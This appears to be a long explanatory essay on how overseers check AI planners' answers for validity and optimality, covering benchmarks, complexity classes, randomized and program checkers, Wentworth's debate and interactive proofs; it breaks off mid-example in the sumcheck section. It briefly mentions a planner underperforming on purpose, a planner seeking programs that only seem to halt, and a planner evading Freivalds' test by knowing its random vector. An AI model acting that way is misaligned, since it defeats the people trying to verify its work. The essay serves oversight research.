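# Checking whether an AI planner's solutions are correct and optimal

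## What there is to check in a planner's answer

A planner is a program that takes a stated problem and returns a structured solution, such as a sequence of moves, a timetable, a route or a proof. A learned planner, such as a game-playing network or a large language model, gets its ability from training and can return answers that the people who asked could not have found. An overseer, which may be a person, another program or an institution such as a journal, has to accept or reject those answers with fewer resources than the planner used. The overseer checks them against a specification, a written statement of what counts as a solution and how to score each one.

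Games are the clearest example. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports training a network by the same method on Connect Four, which an exact solver can play without error, and comparing its moves with the solver's. The network matched the solver on 78.5% of its moves, and it made at least one mistake in each of the 60 games it played against itself.

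In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to plan delivery routes without solver software. Of 120 answers, 50 obeyed every rule, including those on capacities and time windows. None of the 50 came within 0.1% of the shortest possible total distance, and the median one was 9.85% too long.

Some answers are proofs. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 copies of a language model, working together as agents, spent 88 hours on a famous question about the equations of fluid motion and produced a proof that the equations can break down. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step, and to verify it. Mathematicians believe the result, but the manuscript is 166 dense pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford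 told NPR how hard it had been to get any human understanding out of it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

Asking whether any of these answers is right combines three questions. The first is whether the solution is valid, meaning that it meets every requirement in the specification. The second is whether it is optimal, meaning that no valid solution does better on the measure being optimized. The third is whether the specification describes what people want. The Connect Four network makes only legal moves, so its answers are valid, but it still plays suboptimally. For the proof, what matters is whether it is valid, and few people care whether a shorter one exists. A delivery company needs the answer to all three questions to be yes.

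### A network of five roads

Take four junctions, s, a, b and t, and five one-way roads between them.

| Road | Cost |
|---|---|
| s to a | 2 |
| s to b | 5 |
| a to b | 1 |
| a to t | 6 |
| b to t | 2 |

The specification requires a route from s to t at the lowest total cost. The planner returns the route s, a, b, t with a claimed cost of 5. To check validity, the overseer confirms that the route starts at s and ends at t, and finds each of its three roads in the table. To check the cost, the overseer adds the road costs 2, 1 and 2 and gets 5. These checks work equally well however the planner found the route.

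Suppose the planner had proposed s, b, t. Both roads exist, 5 plus 2 makes 7, and the route passes as valid at its stated cost. The procedure uses no information about any other route, so a pass is no evidence that a route is the cheapest. An overseer who thinks of s, a, b, t can refute the claim that 7 is the minimum with one more sum, but confirming that 5 is the minimum requires showing that every route costs at least 5. Listing all the routes is feasible on this map, but a map on which the driver makes 30 two-way choices in a row has more than a billion routes, while adding up any one of them still takes only about 30 additions.

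Adding up the cost of an answer is safer than trusting the planner's own figure. Tso and colleagues used their software to recompute the cost of every answer across 200 tasks of various kinds, and found 20 to 34 answers per model with the wrong stated cost. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro returned a correct assignment but reported its cost as 2.3 times the true value.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one. For the claim "this is a route from s to t at cost 5", looking up the roads and adding their costs is both sound and complete.

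A small mistake can make a checker unsound or incomplete. If the programmer forgets that the roads run one way, the checker is unsound because it accepts s, b, a, t, although no road leads from b to a. Assuming that no sensible route has more than two roads makes the checker incomplete, since it then rejects the valid route s, a, b, t. Soundness also depends on the claim being checked. The look-up-and-add procedure is sound for its original purpose but unsound for testing "this is the cheapest route", because it would accept s, b, t, which is not the cheapest.

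Programmers make mistakes when they write checkers. *FrontierOR* (2026), a set of 180 large optimization tasks, tested its checkers on solutions from the commercial solver Gurobi and found overly tight numerical tolerances, incorrectly coded constraints, and differences in how the checker and solver read the data. Fifteen researchers with doctoral-level training then audited everything for three weeks, and the average task still needed two or three rounds of repair.

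Checkers that are themselves language models also make errors. In *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on drone logistics, a model judged 73 mathematical formulations of scheduling problems. It accepted one of the 34 wrong ones and rejected four of the 39 right ones, mostly for breaking requirements that nobody had set. That is a decent record for a cheap reviewer, but the one wrong acceptance shows that the checker is not sound.

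Even a sound checker verifies only the text it is given. A Cambridge-led team reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof often puts stronger conditions on its functions than the corresponding steps of the written paper do. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does contain a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But the successful check of the code does not establish that the 166-page paper is correct as written.

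### Lower bounds and the optimality gap

We can prove a fact about every route without listing them all. In the road network, every route must leave s, and the cheapest road out of s costs 2. Every route must also enter t, and the cheapest road into t costs 2. No single road does both, so every route costs at least 4. A number like this, proven to be no greater than the cost of any valid solution, is called a lower bound. All the costs are whole numbers, so any route cheaper than the planner's, which costs 5, would have to cost exactly 4. A slightly longer argument, given later with the solvers that produce such arguments automatically, raises the bound to 5 and so proves that the planner's route is optimal.

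The optimality gap is the difference between a solution's cost and the optimal cost, or the best lower bound when nobody knows the optimum. Researchers usually state it as a percentage. Tso and colleagues write it as

gap(x) = (f(x) − f(x\*)) / |f(x\*)|

where f(x) is the cost of the proposed solution and f(x\*) the cost of an optimal one. Taking 5 as the optimum, the route s, b, t has a gap of 2/5, or 40%. Measured against the bound of 4 instead, its gap is 3/4, or 75%, and even the optimal route shows a gap of 25%. *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a textbook on optimization heuristics, calls the usual name slightly misleading for this reason: a gap to a bound is a worst-case estimate, and part of it may come from a weak bound rather than a poor solution.

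Many published scores look like optimality gaps but don't measure distance from the optimum. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven recent models with coding tools 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, and compared the results with the solutions that clients had accepted from human experts. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of the plans were valid, and the valid ones averaged 97% to 101% of the experts' quality. But an expert's cost is not a lower bound. If the expert's plan costs 15% more than the optimum, a model's plan that scores 100% does too.

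A claim of optimality can also be wrong when every cost is correct. *KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source routing solver of the same name, built in close collaboration with AI tools. A separate public program recomputes the cost of each route the solver reports to check the arithmetic. Some of the solver's early claims to have found the optimum were still invalid, and the team had to retract and repair them after it began requiring four solves before publishing a claim.

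### Whether the specification describes what people want

Rascoussier and colleagues also give a toy example in which the best schedule depends on how the objective is defined. A van visits two customers, the first of whom opens at time 4. If the van leaves the depot at time 0, it waits two hours at the first customer and returns at time 8. If it leaves at time 2, it also returns at time 8, without waiting. Both schedules are optimal under a specification that minimizes the return time, and a checker with a perfect lower bound will confirm this. But the driver is out for eight hours on the first schedule and six on the second, so if the company pays by the hour, the specification should have minimized the time between departure and return.

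Written briefs also leave things out. In the consulting tasks that Wang and colleagues collected, the planner starts with an incomplete brief, and a simulated client holds further business facts and reveals at most three per question. A plan can therefore satisfy every line of the brief and still break a rule that the planner never asked about.

Mathematics doesn't entirely escape this problem, even though its statements are exact. The Navier–Stokes proof establishes "statement C" of the official prize problem, which allows an outside force to act on the fluid, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no force on it. A later OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is more sharply disputed. Mint reports in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that five physicists compared the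 proof's Lean statement with the problem and declared themselves satisfied in November 2026. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, objects that the official problem text expressly excludes the weak kind of existence that the proof establishes. Checking the proof's steps can't resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which theorem the problem requires. Solutions are even harder to check when nobody has fully written down the goal, and most goals in software and open-ended work are of this kind.

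### What limited oversight limits

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Amodei et al. (2016), who defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman et al. (2022), who defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Human oversight can be limited in several ways, which need different remedies.

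Time is an obvious limit on human checking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision stops scaling once an agent acts faster than a person can review its work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, which is too long for any human to read through.

An overseer may also lack the computing power to check a planner's answer. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts chess engines with tablebases, which list the outcome under best play for every position with few enough pieces. Engines find strong moves, but in most positions they offer no absolute guarantee. Nobody has the computing power to extend tablebases to the full board, so for most of a game there is no exact standard for checking a learned player's moves.

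Even specialists can lack the expertise to understand a whole proof. The five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof wrote of its 1,147 pages that "we do not claim to fully understand" them. They could still compare the formal statement with the problem, a much smaller job than understanding the whole proof, and let Lean check the steps.

Finally, the overseer may have no access to the planner's reasoning. Sometimes an institution withholds it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* recounts that the 1,147 pages stayed private for about a month, until the physicists published them. A neural network's reasoning is hard to read because it consists of numbers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly overcame this for a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found that particular internal channels store the network's future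 moves, so a person with access to those channels can read much of the plan before the network carries it out.

The overseer can still do the look-up-and-add check on the road network despite all of these shortages, because it is quick, requires no insight into routing, and doesn't depend on how the planner reasoned. The shortages are a much bigger problem when the overseer wants to know whether a better solution exists.

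### Why an overseer should care about optimality

For some purposes, it is enough to check that a plan is valid. The most obvious reason to check optimality too is that a valid plan can be wasteful. A delivery fleet following the median valid plan from the *ConstraintBench* models would drive nearly a tenth further than necessary every day without breaking any rule in the specification. By contrast, *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes a language model, trained specifically for such problems, whose routes were all valid and had consistently low optimality gaps. For models that answer directly from a description in words, though, the survey *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the shortfall against specialized algorithms widens rapidly as customers are added.

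A poor plan can also be a sign of a bug in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes work that counts a policy as having a bug whenever another policy does better. *Learning from the Test* (2026) applies a similar idea by training challenger agents to expose such "optimality bugs". A challenger that does better proves that the policy is not optimal, but failing to find one proves little, since the challengers may share the policy's weakness.

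The cause of a suboptimal solution can be hard to identify. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level. A checker that tests only validity would accept those moves, and an overseer who counted steps would see only waste. The researchers traced the pacing to a need for more computation before committing to a plan, a limit that the network's successes had hidden. A planner might also underperform on purpose, which can be indistinguishable from a lack of ability when viewed from the outside.

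Several kinds of evidence bear on how well an overseer can check a planner's answers. Complexity theory can show which claims have short checks and what a weak verifier can learn by questioning a strong prover, but its theorems concern whole classes of problems rather than any particular planner. Solvers that prove their answers can settle optimality for a single problem, if they finish. In games with known best play, researchers can measure exactly how far a learned policy falls short, but these games must be small or simple enough to solve exactly. Experiments on language models with exact checkers give reliable counts of valid and optimal answers, but only on the tasks the experimenters chose. Experiments with fallible checkers estimate how many wrong answers get through and what happens when a planner optimizes against the checker's mistakes. Real AI output in mathematics and software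 is the only evidence from problems whose answers nobody knew beforehand, but it is also the least controlled, because the laboratories decide which results to announce.

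## What complexity theory says about checking and finding

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. It mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n, from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. *Computational Complexity*, a standard textbook by Arora and Barak, gives the example of a host who wants to invite the largest possible group of acquaintances who all get along. With 70 acquaintances there are about 10²¹ possible groups, and each further acquaintance doubles the number. But if a planner proposes a group of 30, the host can check that they all get along by looking up 435 pairs in a list of who dislikes whom.

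This difference between finding and checking is the main theoretical reason to hope that a weak overseer can supervise a strong planner. Checking is easier than finding for some questions about a plan, but not for others.

### Four classes of planning question

Theorists usually work with yes-no questions, so they replace "what is the shortest tour?" with "is there a tour no longer than k?" They group these questions into classes.

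| Class | Questions it contains | Planning example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time | Is there a road route from s to t that costs at most k? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | Is there a tour of all these cities no longer than k? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a certificate | Is this tour the shortest? |
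| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can any sequence of actions, however long, reach the goal? |

A certificate is extra data that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search. For the claim that a tour no longer than k exists, the certificate is the tour itself, and the overseer adds up the lengths of its legs. A short plan can also serve as its own certificate. The overseer checks it one action at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length.

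Lecture notes from the University of Washington define NP and coNP with formulas that differ in a single symbol. Let x be the input, let y be a candidate certificate of at most polynomial length, and let R be a polynomial-time check. Then:

- for a question in NP, the answer is yes exactly when R(x, y) is true for some y;
- for a question in coNP, the answer is yes exactly when R(x, y) is true for every y.

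For the question "is this tour the shortest?", y is another tour, and R is true if y is no shorter than the given tour. As in the road map example, a single shorter tour disproves the claim, but confirming it requires showing that no other tour is shorter.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, because an overseer who can find the answer quickly needs no certificate. NP and coNP both lie inside PSPACE, because a program can try every candidate certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in the class.

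The five-road network from the previous section is an easy case. A program can find the cheapest route by working outward from s and recording the lowest cost of reaching each junction, without listing the routes, so the problem is in P. An overseer who doubts that a route is the cheapest can solve the problem again. The overseer no longer has that option when the planner has to visit every junction and return home.

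### Why optimality is harder to check than validity

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits each of a set of cities once and returns to the start. *NPC Pill #2* (2014), a blog post by Marzio De Biasi, states the overseer's version, which is to decide, given the cities, the distances and a tour, whether the tour visits each city exactly once and has minimal length. This problem is coNP-complete. De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, credits the result to Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz, whose proof he learned of only after publishing his own.

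An example makes the result easier to see. Suppose that some pairs of n towns have a direct rail link and are at distance 1, while all other pairs are at distance 2. We already know a path along direct links through all n towns, but its two ends have no link between them. Closing the path into a tour adds 2, so the tour has length (n − 1) + 2 = n + 1. A shorter tour would have to have length n and use only direct links, so ours is optimal exactly when no such tour exists. De Biasi also proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even when the path is given. Confirming that our tour is optimal therefore means confirming that the answer to this NP-complete question is no.

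Some optimal tours probably have no short certificate of optimality. If a single polynomial-time checker could verify a short certificate for every optimal tour, then the problem of deciding whether a tour is the shortest would be in NP. Every problem in coNP can be translated into this one, so NP and coNP would be equal. Most theorists believe they are different. If they are, then for any polynomial-time checker the overseer chooses, and any polynomial limit it sets on the length of certificates, there are optimal tours that the planner cannot certify within the limit, even with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

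The conclusion covers only some tours. In many problems, as on the five-road map, a short argument gives a lower bound equal to the cost of the planner's solution.

Other claims of optimality can be harder still to check. In a 2007 draft of their textbook, Arora and Barak discuss the claim that a logical formula of a certain standard form is the shortest one that gives the same outputs. To refute it, a critic has to produce a shorter formula and show that it agrees with the original on all 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the number of variables. So the claim has no obvious short certificate, whether it is true or false. Claude Shannon wrote in 1949 that designing a circuit is hard and that proving it the most economical one is harder. An overseer faces a similar problem when a planner claims to have written the shortest program for a task.

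An overseer who accepts weaker proof can get around the lack of short certificates. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under extra assumptions, every computation has a short certificate that it was carried out correctly. False certificates exist in such a system, but finding one would take more computing power than any realistic planner has. The planner still has to carry out the search that the certificate certifies.

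### Plans too long to check

A tour of 100 cities has 100 legs, so an overseer can at least read it, but a plan made of actions can be far longer than the description of the problem it solves. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a simplified form of the language of STRIPS, an early planning system from the Stanford Research Institute. A problem in this language consists of a finite list of true-or-false conditions, a starting state, a goal and a set of operators (the available actions). Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before it can take effect, and postconditions, which hold afterwards.

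One of Bylander's examples has three blocks. Block C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Twelve conditions, such as "C is on A" and "B is clear", describe every possible state. A valid plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The overseer checks it by looking up each move's preconditions in the list of conditions that currently hold, then updating the list. A short certificate also shows that the plan is optimal. A and B must move because neither is where the goal puts it, and C must move because it is on top of A, so every plan needs at least three moves.

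Bylander proved, however, that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. The proof that polynomial memory is enough uses repeated halving. With n conditions there are at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To decide whether one state can lead to another within a given number of steps, a program tries every state as a halfway point and runs the same test on each half. After about n halvings, only single steps remain. The program may run for longer than the age of the universe, but it has to store only about n states at a time.

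Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating an arbitrary computer with polynomial memory into a planning problem. Some conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, others record what the computer is about to do, and three operators carry out each step of its program. A plan exists exactly when the computer would output yes. No operator in the translation needs more than two preconditions and two postconditions, so planning is this hard even when the actions are simple.

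A row of switches shows how long a shortest plan can be. There are n switches, all off, and the goal is to turn them all on. An action can turn on a switch only if all the switches to its right are already on, and it then turns those off. With three switches, writing 1 for on, the states run

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111.

The switches act as a binary counter. Only one action is possible in each state, so the only plan without wasted steps has 2ⁿ − 1 steps for n switches. With 60 switches, the specification fits on a few pages and the plan has more than 10¹⁸ steps. Each step is trivial to check, but a computer checking a billion steps per second would need 36 years to check the whole plan.

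In this example, a person can spot the counting pattern and prove in a few lines that the plan works. But if every solvable planning problem had a short proof that a fixed checker could verify in polynomial time, planning would be in NP and NP would equal PSPACE, which theorists consider very unlikely. So for some planning problems, a planner could determine that a solution exists but have no short proof of it.

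Limiting the length of plans removes much of the difficulty. If the specification allows only plans whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem, a valid plan is its own certificate, and deciding whether one exists drops from PSPACE to NP. But the limit itself must be small. Bylander also considered whether a plan of at most k steps exists, with k given as part of the problem. That question is still PSPACE-complete, because k can be very large and still be short to write. For example, 2⁶⁰ takes only 61 binary digits.

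In some planning problems, plans stay short without an explicit limit. If operators can make conditions true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and finding a plan is NP-complete. If, in addition, each operator's only precondition is that one particular condition is true, and the operator makes only one condition true, finding a plan becomes easy, but finding a shortest plan remains NP-complete. Stacking blocks is similar. Anyone can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom, but finding the fewest moves is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In such problems, an overseer may be able to find a valid plan without the planner, yet be unable to tell whether the planner's plan is the shortest.

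### Checking a product with random numbers

An overseer that accepts a tiny chance of error can sometimes check an answer much faster than it could compute it. The classic example is a test for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The University of Washington's *CSE525* course notes describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

Multiplying two n by n matrices (square tables of numbers) A and B by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Suppose a planner returns a matrix C as the product AB. Freivalds' algorithm checks this by picking a random vector r, a column of n zeros and ones, and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-by-vector multiplications of about n² steps each, without computing AB.

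Take these matrices, written row by row:

- A = (1, 2), (3, 4)
- B = (2, 0), (1, 3)
- claimed C = (4, 6), (10, 13)

The true product has 12 in the bottom right corner, not 13. There are four possible vectors r.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | reject |

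Two of the four vectors expose the error, so a single round misses it with probability 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product proposed by a language model, gives a short proof that no wrong product is more likely to pass. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry of D in row j and column k is not zero. Fix all the entries of r except the kth. Changing the kth entry from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dr, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. The overseer therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

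A correct product always passes, so one failure proves an error. Raskhodnikova (2022) explains in *Randomness in Computing* that if the overseer repeats the test with k independent vectors, a wrong product passes every round with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, those rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. Raskhodnikova adds that the fastest known check without randomness is to compute the product again.

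The bound holds even if the planner tries to cheat, because the probability comes from the overseer's coin tosses, not from assumptions about which mistakes planners make. But the overseer must choose r after the planner has committed to C. A planner that knew r in advance could put its errors in the columns where r is zero. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding can make a correct product look slightly wrong.

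Checking an answer saves an overseer work only when it takes fewer steps than finding the answer, and that depends on what the overseer wants to check. *Maverick* (2026) is about checking language-model computations that one machine hands over to another, which are mostly matrix multiplication. It points out that for the product of a matrix and a single vector, Freivalds' test takes about as many steps as doing the calculation directly.

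### Program checkers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops the same idea for other problems. A program checker tests whether a program's output on a particular input is correct, partly by running the program on other inputs. It treats the program as a black box, using only its outputs.

*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Manuel Blum's original definition of a program checker. The checker receives a program, an input and a confidence parameter k. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must output "buggy" with at least that probability. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on some other, either output is allowed. Kompella and Adleman add that a useful checker must run much faster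 than any program that solves the problem. Otherwise the overseer could run a trusted program and compare the two answers.

Their own checker is for a calculation used in encryption, finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. Suppose a program gives 4 as the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and has the program calculate the remainders for 3² and 3⁷, which are 2 and 3. Since 3⁵ × 3² = 3⁷, the product of the first two remainders should leave the third when divided by 7, but 4 × 2 = 8 leaves 1. The right answer, 5, passes the test because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves 3. A program that always answers 1 would also pass, so the checker first establishes that the program is right on most exponents, starting with ones small enough to calculate directly. For an exponent of about 1,000 binary digits, the usual method takes on the order of 1,000 multiplications.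 The checker's work grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is about 10, times a factor that depends on the confidence required.

Checkers do not always save time. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that Blum and Kannan's checkers may rerun the program on altered inputs and can take longer than the original calculation. Some answers are also harder to check than others. A grant abstract reproduced on Grantome describes programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. A yes is easy to check if the program supplies the matching, but a no requires an interactive proof, in which the overseer questions the program with random challenges. Some problems have no known checker. For NP-complete problems, *Computationally Sound Proofs* obtains checkers only by broadening Blum's definition and assuming that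 a special type of proof exists.

### What the theory leaves open

Nearly all these hardness results rest on conjectures, since nobody has proved that P differs from NP or that NP differs from coNP. Arora and Barak write that complexity theorists can still rarely prove that a problem has no efficient algorithm, because such a proof has to rule out infinitely many algorithms. If P equaled NP, coNP would equal P too, and an overseer could check in polynomial time whether a tour is optimal, although a polynomial such as n¹⁰⁰ would be no help in practice.

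The classes also describe worst cases, so a problem counts as hard if some of its inputs are hard, even if a company never encounters one of them. Bylander cites evidence that NP-complete problems are difficult only within narrow ranges, and his own work showing that most planning problems of certain random kinds can be solved efficiently. A delivery company therefore can't infer from coNP-completeness whether today's route is hard to certify.

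But some hard cases can mislead an overseer who relies on spot checks. In *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978) constructed maps with one optimal tour and a huge number of bad tours that small changes cannot improve. On their map with 80 cities, more than 185 million tours are tied for second place. These tours can be arbitrarily long, and changing fewer than 30 of the 80 legs improves none of them. An overseer who tried swapping a few legs would find no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the tour was close to optimal.

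Checking that an answer is nearly optimal can be as hard as checking that it is optimal. In the railway example, suppose the distance between unlinked towns is 10n instead of 2. The known tour now has length (n − 1) + 10n, or 1,099 for 100 towns. If a round trip along direct links exists, the optimum is 100, and the known tour is about eleven times as long. If none exists, every tour includes at least one unlinked pair, so the known tour is optimal. Telling these two cases apart is exactly as hard as before, so even the claim "this tour is at most ten times the optimal length" can be hard to confirm. Finding good tours is hard for the same reason. *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977) showed that, unless P equals NP, methods that improve a tour by a series of quick local changes can end arbitrarily far from the optimum.

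These examples rely on detours through a third town being far shorter than the direct route, which would not happen on a road map. When the direct route is never longer than a detour, fast methods can guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one. The difficulty of checking near-optimality therefore depends heavily on the problem.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people are wrong to take the conjecture that P and NP differ as support for a general rule that checking is easier than finding. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he says the conjecture supports only the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than finding among those problems.

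His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that just prints "hello" halts. But no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a procedure H could. Then we could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D halts exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

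One reply is that an overseer can ask for a program that obviously halts and send back anything it can't check, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. This works well for Wentworth's example. Suppose the overseer accepts only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and no part of the program calls itself. This checker is sound because all such programs halt, though it is incomplete because it rejects many other programs that also halt. The incompleteness doesn't hinder the planner, which can easily write a program that passes.

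Wentworth answers that a planner might be working against the overseer and look for programs that seem to halt but don't. This is a serious problem for an overseer that goes by appearances, but not for one that uses the rule about loops, because every program that satisfies the rule halts. Rejecting whatever it can't check keeps an overseer safe only if it can reliably tell what it has checked. Defenders of the reply add that a second AI can point out hidden flaws, which are then usually easy to confirm. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. The argument continues over tasks such as reviewing papers and writing secure software, where the evidence is practical rather than mathematical.

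The reply is much weaker for optimality. A planner asked for any halting program can choose one that is easy to check, but the distances between cities determine which tours are shortest. If none of the optimal tours has a short certificate of optimality, the overseer will reject every correct answer, however many times the planner tries. The overseer can avoid this only by asking for less, such as a tour with a proof that it is within 5% of the optimum, and sometimes there is no short proof of that either.

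Another reply to Wentworth is that checking can never be harder than finding, because the checker can rerun the planner's method and compare the answers. This is right about complexity classes, but it assumes that the overseer has as much computing power as the planner and already knows that the method is correct. An overseer of a learned planner usually has neither. If a network returns the wrong tour, it is likely to do so again when rerun.

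Another example from the same debate is the product of two large primes. Anyone can multiply the primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy with the factors. An overseer who receives 10,403 together with 101 and 103 needs one multiplication and two primality tests. The problem was hard to check only because the planner had discarded the factors. An overseer should therefore ask for a certificate, such as the factors, along with the answer. But a learned planner may have no certificate to give, because a network can output an excellent tour without having computed anything that proves the tour optimal.

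### Checking one answer or the whole planner

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that there is no general method for checking a planner once and then trusting all its answers. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Always returns a valid route" is one example.

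The proof uses the halting problem. Given any program Q, we can build a route planner that first runs Q and then, if Q halts, solves the routing problem correctly. This planner always returns a valid route if and only if Q halts. A procedure that could decide whether any given planner always returns valid routes could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent someone from proving that a particular program is correct, especially one written with a proof in mind. It also doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs, because the overseer could in principle try every input. In practice, trying every input is usually hopeless. For example, a puzzle on a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds of square has about 10⁶⁰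 possible layouts.

Checking each answer as it arrives avoids the problem. According to the abstract on Grantome, people who run a program on only a few inputs need to establish only that those few outputs are right. For a route planner, this means adding up today's route. Kompella and Adleman add that the check covers the hardware and operating system as well as the program, and that nobody has to design a new checker when a different program takes over the same task. However, the overseer has to check every answer, and when one fails, the overseer still has no right answer to replace it.

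## Questioning a stronger prover: interactive proofs and debate

An overseer can read a planner's certificate without questioning the planner, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares to reading a proof in a book. An overseer who can also ask the planner randomly chosen questions can check many claims that probably have no short certificate.

In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier runs in polynomial time and can make random choices. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. The verifier is complete and sound in the same sense as the earlier checkers, except that a dishonest prover has a small chance, called the soundness error, of getting a false claim accepted.

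The coin tosses keep the prover from predicting the verifier's questions. If it could predict them all, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary certificate, so the conversation could prove only what a certificate can.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum with an enormous number of terms without adding them up. The terms are the values of a polynomial for every combination of 0s and 1s in its variables. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

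Take g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 1 modulo 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 1, 3 and 4, which sum to 9. An honest prover convinces the verifier as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 9. It adds up over y only and sends the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 2.
2. The verifier sets x to 0 and to 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and works out 5 × 10 + 2 = 52. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
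3. The prover sends g(10, y) = 21 + 10y.
4. The verifier sets y to 0 and to 1, gets 21 and 31, and confirms that they add up to 52. It picks another random number, say 7, and gets 21 + 70 = 91.
5. The verifier works out g(10, 7) = 20 + 70 + 1 = 91 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

This saves no work with two variables, but with 60 variables the verifier needs only 60 short messages and one evaluation of g to check a sum of more than 10¹⁸ terms.

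Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. It can't send 5x + 2, because 2 and 7 don't add up to 12, so it has to send a different line, such as 8x + 2, which gives 2 and 10. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and these agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover is safe and can be honest from then on. If the verifier picks 10, the prover has to defend the value 82 when the true value is 52.

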